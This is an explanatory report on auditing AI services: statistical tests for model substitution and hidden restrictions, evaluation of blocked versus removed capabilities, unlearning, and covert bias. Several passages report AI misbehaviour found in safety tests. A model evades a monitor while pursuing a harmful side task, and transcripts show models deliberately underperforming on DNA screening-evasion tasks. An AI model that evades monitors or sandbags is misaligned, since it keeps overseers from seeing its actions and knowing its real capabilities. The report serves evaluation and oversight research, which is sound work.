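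*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies content missing from DeepSeek's answers by comparing the question, the reasoning the model writes before answering, and the final answer. If the reasoning mentions a protest and the answer doesn't, the model left out information it had. Models also drop irrelevant material between reasoning and answer, so the auditor needs to measure how much they drop on ordinary questions for comparison. The method doesn't work when a service hides the reasoning or shows only a summary.

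Software can sort large numbers of replies, but many of its flags can be wrong when few replies are sanitised. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* uses a classifier that is 91% accurate at separating sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text. If it is wrong 9% of the time on both kinds, and 50 of 1,000 replies are sanitised, it would flag about 46 of those and about 86 of the others, so only around a third of its flags would be right. An auditor can use it to choose which replies people should read, but shouldn't report the number of flags as the number of censored answers.

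### Checking which model is answering

Matched pairs show whether the help gets worse, but not whether a different model is giving it. The simplest check is the model name that the service returns with its answer, but the auditor may have reason to doubt it. Researchers have developed statistical tests for whether the model has been swapped, mainly to catch companies that sell access to one model and run a cheaper one.

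Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a collection of replies from the service with a collection from a reference model. In their main test, each model continues 25 short passages from Wikipedia about ten times each, giving roughly 250 replies per model. The test compares replies to the same prompt, counting the positions at which two replies have the same word piece, or the same character if the service returns plain text. The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

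MMD = (average match between two reference replies) + (average match between two service replies) − 2 × (average match between one of each)

Suppose a prompt can be answered only "yes" or "no", and the reference model replies "yes" 50% of the time and the service 90% of the time. Two reference replies match with a probability of 0.5, two service replies with a probability of 0.82, and a reference reply and a service reply with a probability of 0.5. The statistic is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the two models behaved identically, it would be zero apart from random variation. The auditor can estimate that variation by shuffling the replies between the two collections many times and recalculating the statistic each time.

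With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one company's version of one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. At the 1% false-alarm rate they used, chance would explain fewer than one. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model, did.

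A flag means the replies differ, but they may not be worse. On a coding test, larger differences in the statistic correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how a dishonest company could avoid detection. It could send only some requests to the cheaper model. When a quantised copy wrote 20% of the replies, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. The company could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model. Asking the model its name didn't help much, since a hidden instruction could make it give a different name.

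Comparing a service's replies with those of a local copy can also make an honest company look dishonest. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely next word, then sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies. No service's replies ever matched the local ones exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each word, are a stronger signal. But companies can withhold them, and Anthropic didn't provide any when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

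*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that is harder to recognise. The auditor sends the service 100 ordinary user prompts, once each, and generates 100 replies to each prompt on a local copy of the model. The local copy scores every reply, including the service's, by how surprising its words are. The auditor then ranks the service's reply to each prompt among the local ones, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest.

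If the models are the same, the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. With only four prompts, ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are perfectly even and give 0.02. Ranks of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78, because the service's replies are all unusually surprising to the local model.

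In repeated trials, the test flagged a Llama model 96% of the time at one company, Nebius, and 99% of the time at another, Novita. The string-matching test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored it, the string-matching test's rate fell to 21%. Neither test could reliably detect the mildest quantisation. The rank test also needs the model's weights.

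### Newer tests, and the share they can detect

Several studies from 2026 deal with services that change over time or send only some requests elsewhere. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that make a model almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words. A tiny change to the model can then sharply change how often each word comes first. They collect 50 replies to each of five such prompts at the start, and three replies to each at every later check. Their statistic is the average total variation distance between the old and new mixes of first words, which runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for no overlap.

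Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company redirected a Mistral model to an entirely different one. Checking every hour would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method doesn't need the model's weights, so it could also monitor a closed model, provided the service shows the first word the model produces and allows a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the replies are). It can detect that something has changed, but not what, and it can't detect a restriction that was in place before monitoring began.

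*KBF* (2026), short for "knowledge boundary as fingerprint", measures how large the rerouted share of requests must be for a test to detect it. The test compares batches of answers from the service with batches from the expected model, using a sign test, which counts how often one comes out higher. In simulations with stored replies from Claude Opus and a substitute, Kimi K2, the test caught the switch 95% of the time when 34% of requests went to Kimi K2. A second round of questions reduced the required share to 23%. With Claude Sonnet as the expected model and GLM-5 as the substitute, the required shares were 75% and 55%. The test would probably miss a service that rerouted a tenth of these questions.

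*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of replies came from another model, using a budget of 80 queries. Companies can also change a model's settings without replacing it.

| What changed | Estimated share from another model | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly different temperature | 4% | 8% |
| Much higher temperature | 11% | 30% |
| Temperature of zero | 30% | 60% |
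| Reasoning effort, lowest against highest | 14% | 61% |
| Different model | 53% | 78% |

The test correctly ignores a small change in temperature, but it flags a large change in reasoning effort almost as often as a new model. A mistake like OpenAI's accidental cut to thinking time in January 2026 could therefore look like a model substitution. The estimated share of replies written by another model distinguishes the two cases better than the flag does, although the estimate was only 53% when another model had written every reply.

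*API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty. Companies rarely document their temperature, default system prompt and software, so a service's replies may differ from a reference copy's even when the company is running the claimed model. The test allows for these legitimate choices and checks whether the replies are still too unlikely to have come from that model. The auditor needs only the text of the replies from the service, but must again have the model's weights.

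For closed models, outsiders can at least compare resellers' services with the developer's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test to compare three unofficial sellers with the official services, across eight model configurations and four sets of questions. One seller's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on maths and science questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a seller, since the test covers only the questions asked. The comparison also couldn't reveal a restriction in the official service, because it treats that service as genuine.

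A test for a hidden safety restriction has to use prompts that trigger it. Wikipedia passages would never have triggered Fable 5's safeguard on AI development, so the service would have passed a test that used them, however badly it answered engineers. Zhu and colleagues' test works with ordinary prompts, including those on the suspected topic, but an auditor would have needed Fable 5's weights to run it.

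An auditor can also send a message on the suspected topic and then ask identifying questions in the same conversation to check whether the service has switched models. However, *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model that takes over partway through a conversation tends to resemble the one before it. When Claude Haiku replaced Claude Sonnet, the detection rate at the fifth turn was 54%, compared with 87% when Haiku had written the whole conversation. Training the detector on such handovers raised the rate only to 62%. If the service reroutes each request separately, it is better to start a new conversation for each test prompt.

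### False alarms

A difference between two sets of replies can have many causes, and most of them have nothing to do with safety.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Together AI's redirected Mistral model | Read the changelog and repeat the comparison prompts |
| Server load | The number of requests a server processes together can slightly change the calculations | Mix both halves of the pairs throughout the day |
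| Random variation | Three replies happen to agree | Fix the number of runs in advance and repeat the test |
| Changed system prompt | Three incidents with Grok on X in 2025 | Test through the API without the app's instructions |
| Changed settings | Less reasoning time | Measure the effect of changing the setting on purpose |
| Technical fault | Errors in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 | Test again after the company repairs it |
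| Formatting | A missing space | Clean up both sets of replies in the same way |

Chauvin and colleagues note that the fault at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at its worst, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Random variation is a particular problem for very small tests. If a model is equally likely to give either of two words, three replies will all give the same word a quarter of the time, which makes it look as though the model always gives that word. Chauvin and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over several prompts and counting only changes that lasted at least four days.

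Checking repeatedly also produces false alarms. An auditor who runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every day for 23 days has a 69% chance of at least one alarm even if nothing has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, which accumulate evidence over time and let an auditor check the results at any time without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

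Matched pairs protect against many of these causes, since a new model, a busy server or a fault should affect weather code and training code alike. They don't protect against an ordinary update that makes the model worse at one subject. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that an endpoint's behaviour can vary even when the company considers the model unchanged. The auditor should therefore learn how much the service normally varies by running the same test for a week or two when no change is suspected.

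### What only the developer can show

An outside audit can provide good evidence that a service gives worse help on one topic, but usually can't establish why. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026), an audit of whether AI companies inflate their bills, treats its results as grounds for further investigation and keeps the companies anonymous to avoid false accusations. An auditor who suspects a hidden restriction has the same reason to repeat the test and ask the developer for an explanation before naming it publicly.

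The developer's logs could show whether a classifier flagged a request, which model answered, and whether the service changed the prompt or added a steering vector. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually have no control over this internal logging. Logs could also show whether a restriction applied only to certain accounts, which an auditor using other accounts would not see. The reason for the restriction may appear only in internal documents.

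Secure hardware could settle part of this without anyone opening the logs. Cai and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can prove which code and weights they ran. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced the rate of output by less than 3%. But the company has to choose to offer it, and the proof covers only what happens inside the protected area, so it would still be valid if the service altered a prompt before it got there.

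An inspector with access could rerun the same requests with the safeguard on and off. The weights, settings and prompts would be identical, so any consistent difference would come from the safeguard. The inspector could also estimate how often the safeguard acts. If it were as narrow as Fable 5's, a random sample of 1,000,000 requests would be enough to get within about a tenth of the true rate. Finding out whether the model could do the restricted task at all would require separate tests of its underlying capability.

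The inspector still depends on the logs being complete. To check this, someone outside the company can use accounts the company doesn't know about to send requests that should trigger the safeguard, and the inspector can then look for those requests in the logs. If 50 are sent and only 40 are logged, the safeguard either didn't trigger on the other ten or triggered without being logged. Rerunning those ten would help show which.

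## Testing whether a capability was removed or only blocked

An inspector can learn what a safeguard does to a request by rerunning it with the safeguard on and off, but needs a separate test to find out what the model itself can do. Suppose a service stops helping people write attacks on web browsers. If the developer has only blocked the skill, anyone who finds a jailbreak or steals the model's weights can still use it.

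### Three measurements

The evaluator needs a task with a clear score, such as building a working attack on a known flaw, and should decide in advance what score would be worrying. One sensible threshold is what people can already do with the best model open to everyone. The evaluator then measures the task under three conditions:

1. Without restrictions: the classifiers are off and, if the model has learned to refuse such tasks, a helpful-only version takes its place.
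2. With restrictions: the same tasks go through the service that ordinary users get.
3. After determined effort: skilled outsiders try to raise the score, either by getting past the safeguards or by getting better work out of the model with more time, better tools or extra training.

| Without restrictions | With restrictions | After determined effort | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Blocked, and the block held |
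| High | Low | High | Blocked, but the block failed |
| Low | Low | High | Unexpressed |
| Low | Low | Low | Absent, as far as anyone can tell |

An unexpressed capability is present in a model's weights but doesn't show up in an ordinary test. This can happen because the prompt was poor, the model lacked a tool it needed, or the model held back.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a long task and a harmful side task while avoiding detection by a second model that monitors it. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded with the standard instructions, but it succeeded 9.2% of the time with a prompt that Anthropic had optimised for the purpose. An evaluator who had tried only the standard instructions might have concluded that the model lacked the capability. A finding that a capability is absent is therefore always provisional,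 and a report that makes one should describe how hard the testers tried to elicit it.

### How much the block on attacks can prevent

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 suit this procedure because they share the same weights, so any consistent performance gap between them comes from the service around the model. Anthropic ran its security tests on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off, so those results give the unrestricted score. Fable 5 routes flagged security requests to Opus 4.8, so that older model's score is roughly the capability that remains available when the block works.

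ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build an attack. It can earn up to 16 flags for steps that range from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 flags and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. If every attempt were switched to Opus 4.8, an attacker would therefore get about five fewer flags per attempt. The lost flags would mostly be for the later, more dangerous steps if the models earn their flags in order.

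In the runs behind these scores, the test software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. Without these prompts, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 flags. The small difference suggests that stopping early had caused it to miss few flags that it could easily have found.

The gap between the two models varies a great deal from one security task to another.

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Gap |
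|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |
| Find a flaw and crash the program (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 points |
| Find a flaw and use it to write to memory, or do worse (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |
| Turn a known Firefox crash into a working attack | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |

Switching models barely hinders someone who wants to reproduce a known flaw, but it greatly hinders someone who wants a finished attack on Firefox. Defenders often reproduce known flaws, so blocking that work hinders them somewhat while preventing little harm. Anthropic eased a similar restriction in September, when it let all users look for flaws in source code with Fable 5.1. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which it considers more common among attackers.

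These scores measure skill under test conditions, not how many people would have used Mythos 5 for a real attack, which would also require a target and a way in.

### What a late flag leaves unknown

Instead of an ExploitBench score for Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, or 99.3%. The episodes were five attempts at each of 41 flaws, both with and without the encouragement. If every safeguard intervention had come at the start and handed the task to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would have scored an average of about 5.6 flags, almost the same as Opus 4.8 alone. On this evidence, the ability to write such attacks is clearly blocked rather than absent.

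But the safeguards took 27 turns on average to flag an episode, and a model can do a lot of work in that time. Anthropic doesn't report how many ExploitBench flags Mythos 5 had earned by then. It may have spent those turns reading code, or it may already have found the step that Opus 4.8 would have missed. The timing could also have varied widely between episodes. If the safeguards caught half the episodes on turn 4 and half on turn 50, the average would still be 27.

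The stronger model's work also stays in the conversation, so Opus 4.8 may get further when it takes over than it would have alone. To measure this, an evaluator could let Opus 4.8 continue each episode from the flag and compare its score with the 5.56 it gets from a fresh start. A score near 5.6 would support Anthropic's view that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8, while a score of 8 would mean that the flag came too late to prevent much of the harm.

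Anthropic had the safeguards off for its published scores, so the classifiers seem to have flagged these episodes without stopping them. If so, the company has complete records from before and after each flag and could publish how many steps had been completed when each flag occurred.

The three unflagged episodes hardly affect the average, but an attacker can try many times. If one attempt in 137 goes unflagged and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has about an even chance that at least one goes unflagged. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a developer can act against an account after the first few flags. It would still help to know whether those three episodes ended in working attacks.

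### After determined effort

For the third measurement, Anthropic built an automated tester from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The tester could send the target model up to 400 messages and go back to an earlier point after a block. It tried to get the target to complete short attack tasks, including some that were fairly simple or had defensive uses.

| Target model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
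| Opus 4.7, with its usual safeguards | 73% |
| Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards | 57% |
| Fable 5 | 5% |

Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. Fable 5 has stronger weights than either, so its failures almost certainly came from refusals and blocks rather than a lack of skill. If the tasks had all been very hard, an evaluator couldn't have told which of these caused a failure.

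The 5% result shows the safeguards held up well against this tester, but it doesn't mean they prevented 95% of the harm. An attacker who wanted one of these simple tasks done could have used Opus 4.8, where the tester succeeded more than half the time. The block matters most for attacks that only the stronger model can write, and the test excluded those by design. The test must also have counted most blocked requests as failures, because if Opus 4.8 had taken over each time, Fable 5's score would probably have been much nearer 57%.

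Outside testers got some answers and partial attacks past the safeguards, but none reported a method that worked reliably on complete attacks of every kind.

Anthropic later changed the set of tasks, ran the test again, and found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5. But the capability behind the block had grown. Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.61 flags on ExploitBench and built 245 working Firefox attacks in 250 attempts, while Fable 5.1 still fell back to Opus 4.8 for security requests. Even if the safeguard is as strong as before, a single failure could therefore do more damage.

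### What the restriction costs in useful work

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 coding tasks that a model does by typing commands. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

On this test, Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, while Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.6. Safeguards that acted in about a fifth of the trials therefore took away 3.7 points, or about 70% of the new model's advantage over the old one. Someone who pays extra for Fable 5 to do this kind of work would care more about the 70% than the 3.7 points.

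The loss is also larger than expected from the number of switches. If each affected trial had lost the average gap of 5.3 points, the overall score would have fallen by about 1.1 points. The actual fall works out to nearly 18 points per affected trial. Mythos 5 may be especially good at the kinds of tasks that trigger the safeguards, or switching models partway through may itself cause failures. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by running Opus 4.8 from the start on the same tasks.

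Chance may also account for part of the gap. With 445 independent trials for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points. But a similar gap appeared in September on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a new set of 66 tasks. Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, each with a standard error of no more than two points.

Anthropic doesn't break the flagged Terminal-Bench trials down by subject. Some may have resembled security work that it meant to block, so part of the loss may be intentional. The safeguards had almost no effect on scores in tests further from security. Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, against 80.3% for Mythos 5, and both scored 85.0% on a test of using a computer.

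The share of trials with a switch can also misrepresent how much work the weaker model did. When Anthropic had teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuild computer programs, the fallback model, Opus 5, took at least one turn in 72% of the episodes but fewer than 1% of all turns. A developer could truthfully call this restriction common by counting episodes or rare by counting turns. The change in the final score is usually more informative than either figure.

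In biology, where Fable 5 launched with a very broad block, how much users lose depends on how much less capable Opus 4.8 is. On the hard questions of BioMysteryBench, a life-sciences test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Anthropic also had six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outdid all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, while the teams took 16 hours. Anthropic treated this as its strongest sign of potentially dangerous expertise, but it also illustrates the help an honest biologist might lose. No team used Opus 4.8, so the exercise doesn't show how much of that help biologists would keep if they were switched to it.

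### Why a refusal can leave the knowledge intact

A model learns most of its facts before it is trained to refuse, and refusal training can change when it uses those facts without erasing them. A trained refusal can still look more like a removed capability than a classifier does, because it is part of the model's own weights.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models and found that different kinds of refusal had different patterns of internal activity. Strengthening any of these patterns had nearly the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. When the researchers suppressed the pattern linked to safety, refusals on safety grounds largely disappeared, but the models still declined 30 to 50% of certain other requests, such as those with missing information.

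The researchers counted refusals but didn't check whether the answers that replaced them were correct, so their results don't measure how much the models knew. The results are still good evidence that refusing is separate from knowing. They may not apply to much larger models, though Anthropic makes a similar assumption when it uses helpful-only versions in its biology tests.

### How much came back after unlearning

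Unlearning is supposed to go further and delete the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of success. Take a question that nobody could answer by guesswork, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has worked, the weights should give no clue to the answer. In mathematical terms:

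I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and Y for the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that answers "I don't know" might still not meet this definition, because its weights could still contain the date.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used further training as a test. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts and then retrained it on four-fifths of them. Since the facts were unrelated, learning the year of one event shouldn't teach the model the year of another. If its accuracy on the remaining fifth went back up, the model must have kept those facts all along. They reported the result as a recovery rate:

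Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The tests covered three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The facts to be unlearned included the years of historical events, general exam questions, and knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking. The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training, so most of that knowledge had remained in the weights after unlearning.

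The recovery rate can overstate how much knowledge has returned, because a model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. If the original model scores 60% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 52.8%, the recovery rate is 88%. But guessing among four choices gives 25%, so even a model with no knowledge left would have a recovery rate of 42%. In this example, the unlearned model has still recovered about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing.

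One result was more hopeful. Deeb and Roger taught the model some invented birthdays, then made it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate after retraining was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, those two methods had removed almost everything. But the model had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training, and knowledge added this way may be easier to erase. A developer who tests unlearning only on such facts could badly overestimate how well it will work on virology.

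Stronger unlearning cost the model much of its useful ability without removing the targeted facts. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of one method until the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of the targeted knowledge.

A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the facts were gone, since each one might be hidden in a different way and retraining on some might not reveal the others. The test also suits separate facts better than skills, because nobody can divide the ability to write code or attack software into unrelated fifths.

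These results are from 2024 and come from a small model. Newer methods may do better, but the underlying difficulty remains. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, methods that change the weights still rest on the assumption that a question-and-answer test can reveal what knowledge is left. Methods that act only while the model runs may suppress the output without removing the knowledge. An evaluator who hears that a developer has "unlearned" a subject should therefore ask for the model's accuracy both before and after further training.

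### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model trains on it. In principle, this comes closest to making a capability absent, since the weights can't store a fact that was never in the training data. Deeb and Roger's model that had never seen the birthdays is a small-scale example of what success would look like, because retraining it on some of the birthdays barely improved its accuracy on the rest.

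The best test of filtering would compare two models with the same design, only one of which was trained on filtered data. The evaluator would give both the same extra training in the dangerous subject and track their scores. In an invented example of this test, a third model has gone through unlearning instead of filtering, and all three answer questions that the extra training didn't cover.

| Accuracy on questions with four choices | Before extra training | After extra training |
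|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 60% | 62% |
| Unlearned model | 28% | 55% |
| Filtered model | 27% | 30% |

Before the extra training, the unlearned and filtered models score equally poorly on the subject. Only the later scores show that the unlearned model had kept the knowledge. The filtered model would eventually learn the subject too, given enough material, so the evaluator should also report how much training each model needed.

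It is hard to filter training data completely. A developer could delete every sentence that gives the World Health Organization's founding year but leave in an article about its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A capable model may also work out a missing step from general chemistry or biology. A model that searches the web can look up what its training left out, so an evaluator should test a filtered model both with and without its tools.

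In 2024, Deeb and Roger called it impractical to filter the huge datasets behind language models and repeat the training. This is a strong objection for an existing model, but the developer has to pay to train the next model anyway, so filtering would only add the work of sorting the data and the loss of any useful knowledge removed with the dangerous material. Anthropic already cleans and filters its training data, partly with classifiers, but it doesn't specify whether it removes dangerous subjects this way. If Anthropic tried to filter out material on software attacks, the Mythos 5 scores show that the model still had plenty of skill at them.

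### When a model holds back

A model can defeat the procedure by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. If it sandbags without restrictions and keeps doing so when testers push it to do better, all three scores are low and the capability looks absent. The developer might then release the model without a safeguard it needs.

To check for this, Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. Of these, 1,700 came from biology tests on the helpful-only version, 500 from security tasks and 240 from tests of AI research. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, gave each transcript a score from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort, and a second score for anything unusual. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold.

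In six of the nine, the model considered refusing but decided to do the task properly. In another, it decided against a trick that would have unfairly improved its score. In the last two, which are more worrying, the model had to design pieces of DNA that would escape the checks meant to catch orders for dangerous sequences, and it wrote in its reasoning that it wouldn't try too hard. Anthropic couldn't tell whether this had made the results worse, because models make similar compromises on this task for ordinary technical reasons.

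Eight of the nine transcripts came from the biology tests, about 0.5% of that group. Anthropic judged the effect small for three reasons: the model usually did dangerous tasks even after expressing doubts, it tended to point out weaknesses in its own work, and some of the most important biology tests involved nothing harmful for it to object to. These arguments are reasonable, but the check could have missed a subtler problem. The grader was a closely related model, and no researcher read the transcripts it had scored as normal. The grader also relied heavily on what the model wrote, so a model that held back without mentioning it might have been scored as normal.

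In SHADE-Arena, the monitor usually caught Mythos 5 because the model mentioned the side task in its reasoning. When the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, the model's success rate rose to 14.4%. This suggests that reading a model's reasoning is a useful safeguard with models like Mythos 5, but would be less dependable if models learned to control what they write there. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best at this of the models it had tested, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

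Evaluators can also look for sandbagging without relying on the model's own words:

- They can train the model briefly on correct solutions to some tasks and then test it on others. A sudden jump suggests that it already had the skill, by the same logic as the unlearning test.
- They can compare easy tasks with hard ones. A model that fails the easy ones and passes the hard ones may be choosing its failures, although badly written tasks can produce the same pattern.
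- They can weaken the model's awareness that it is in a test. Anthropic did this with steering vectors in its tests of behaviour, and one of them made misconduct more common. A similar rise in a capability score would be a warning sign.

These checks don't depend on why the model did badly. If training on a few examples brings out a skill, the evaluator should classify the skill as unexpressed, whether the model was sandbagging or the original prompt was poor.

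### Comparing the costs

| | Filtering | Unlearning | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer can start | Before training | After training | At any time |
| Main cost to honest users | The model knows less about nearby subjects | The model may get worse at unrelated tasks | Some harmless requests meet a refusal or a weaker model |
| Access for vetted users | Needs a second model | Needs a second set of weights | The developer can lift the block |
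| If someone steals the weights | The thief has to teach the model the subject | Further training may bring the knowledge back | The thief has the full capability |
| Correcting a mistake | Retrain the model | Go back to the earlier weights and try again | Update the classifier |

Blocking is by far the easiest approach to adjust, as Anthropic showed by retraining its biology classifier. But the developer has to check requests for as long as the service runs, and the protection depends entirely on those checks and on keeping the weights secure.

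Unlearning has the weakest case of the three on the evidence here. *K-Bench* reports that methods that change the weights risk catastrophic damage to a model's general ability, and Deeb and Roger undid most of the benefit of unlearning with a modest amount of training. Unlearning may still be worth having as an extra layer, because it makes casual misuse harder and an attacker can't retrain a model without access to its weights. But a developer who relies on attackers not having the weights gets much the same protection as from a block, possibly with a greater loss of general ability.

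Filtering training data makes most sense for narrow knowledge that few honest users need, such as how to produce a particular pathogen. It is especially attractive if the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifiers. Filtering is much harder to justify for software attacks, because a model that can't work out how a crash corrupts memory would be little use to an attacker but also couldn't help the maintainer fix the crash.

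## Tracing whether the harm went elsewhere

Even if a block holds against every attack, the people it stops may get what they want another way. The harm may take another form within the same model, or move to another part of the service or to another provider. Developers usually can't detect this displacement from their own figures, because those cover only the requests that reach their service.

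### A simple account

Suppose 1,000 people each send a service one harmful request, and all of them would succeed without a restriction. A new restriction stops 800. Of those 800 people, 240 try another tool, and 120 succeed there. The service counts 800 harms prevented, but the net reduction is 680. In general,

net reduction = B × (1 − m × s)

where B is the number of people stopped, m is the share of them who try elsewhere, and s is the share of those who succeed. Here that gives 800 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 680, so 15% of the apparent reduction was only movement.

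| Quantity | In the example | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests sent | 1,000 | The developer, but only those it recognises as harmful |
| Requests stopped | 800 | The developer, mixed with harmless requests stopped by mistake |
| People who try another tool | 240 | Nobody directly; other providers see arrivals but not why they came |
| People who succeed there | 120 | Another provider, if it checks; nobody, if the model runs on a private computer |
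| Net reduction | 680 | Nobody; it has to be estimated |

If a developer knows only that 800 requests were blocked, the net reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 800. Even the count of 800 may be unreliable. If people retry after a refusal, 800 blocks could come from 200 people who each tried four times.

The two shares are also multiplied together, which limits how much harm moves elsewhere. Even if everyone who was stopped tried another tool and half succeeded, the restriction would still prevent 400 harms. But the harms that move may be worse than the ones that stay. In the original example, each displaced harm would have to be nearly seven times as serious as an average one to cancel the benefit.

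Hiding a restriction changes the share of people who try another tool. People who are refused know to look elsewhere, while those given a deliberately poor answer may stay occupied with it. If hiding the restriction cut the number who try another tool from 240 to 80, and half of those still succeeded, the net reduction would rise to 760. But if 100 of the other people got enough help from their poor answers to do harm, the net reduction would drop to 660, below that of the visible version. The developer would have to test how useful the degraded answers are before claiming any advantage from secrecy.

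### Bias that tests no longer find

Within a single model, a harm can persist in a form that the usual tests don't cover, much as retraining brought back facts that unlearning had seemed to delete. Racial bias is the best-studied example. A model's bias is overt if it appears when a prompt names a racial group, and covert if it appears when the prompt signals race only indirectly, such as through dialect.

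*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds. The researchers paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a version in standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, since speakers of different dialects often write about different subjects.

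For paired tweets, the association between an adjective x and the dialect is

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version)]

where n is the number of pairs. A positive score means that the adjective goes more with African American English. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version of a tweet and 0.1% after the standard version, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

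The tests covered 12 versions of five models, including GPT-4. The adjectives the models most closely associated with the dialect were more negative than any that Americans had chosen to describe African Americans in surveys going back to 1933. When the prompt named African Americans instead of using the dialect, the adjectives were much more positive.

The researchers examined the effect of safety training by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback (people's judgements of which replies are better). The table gives the average favourability of the top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

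| Type of bias | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overt (the prompt names the group) | −0.22 | 1.05 |
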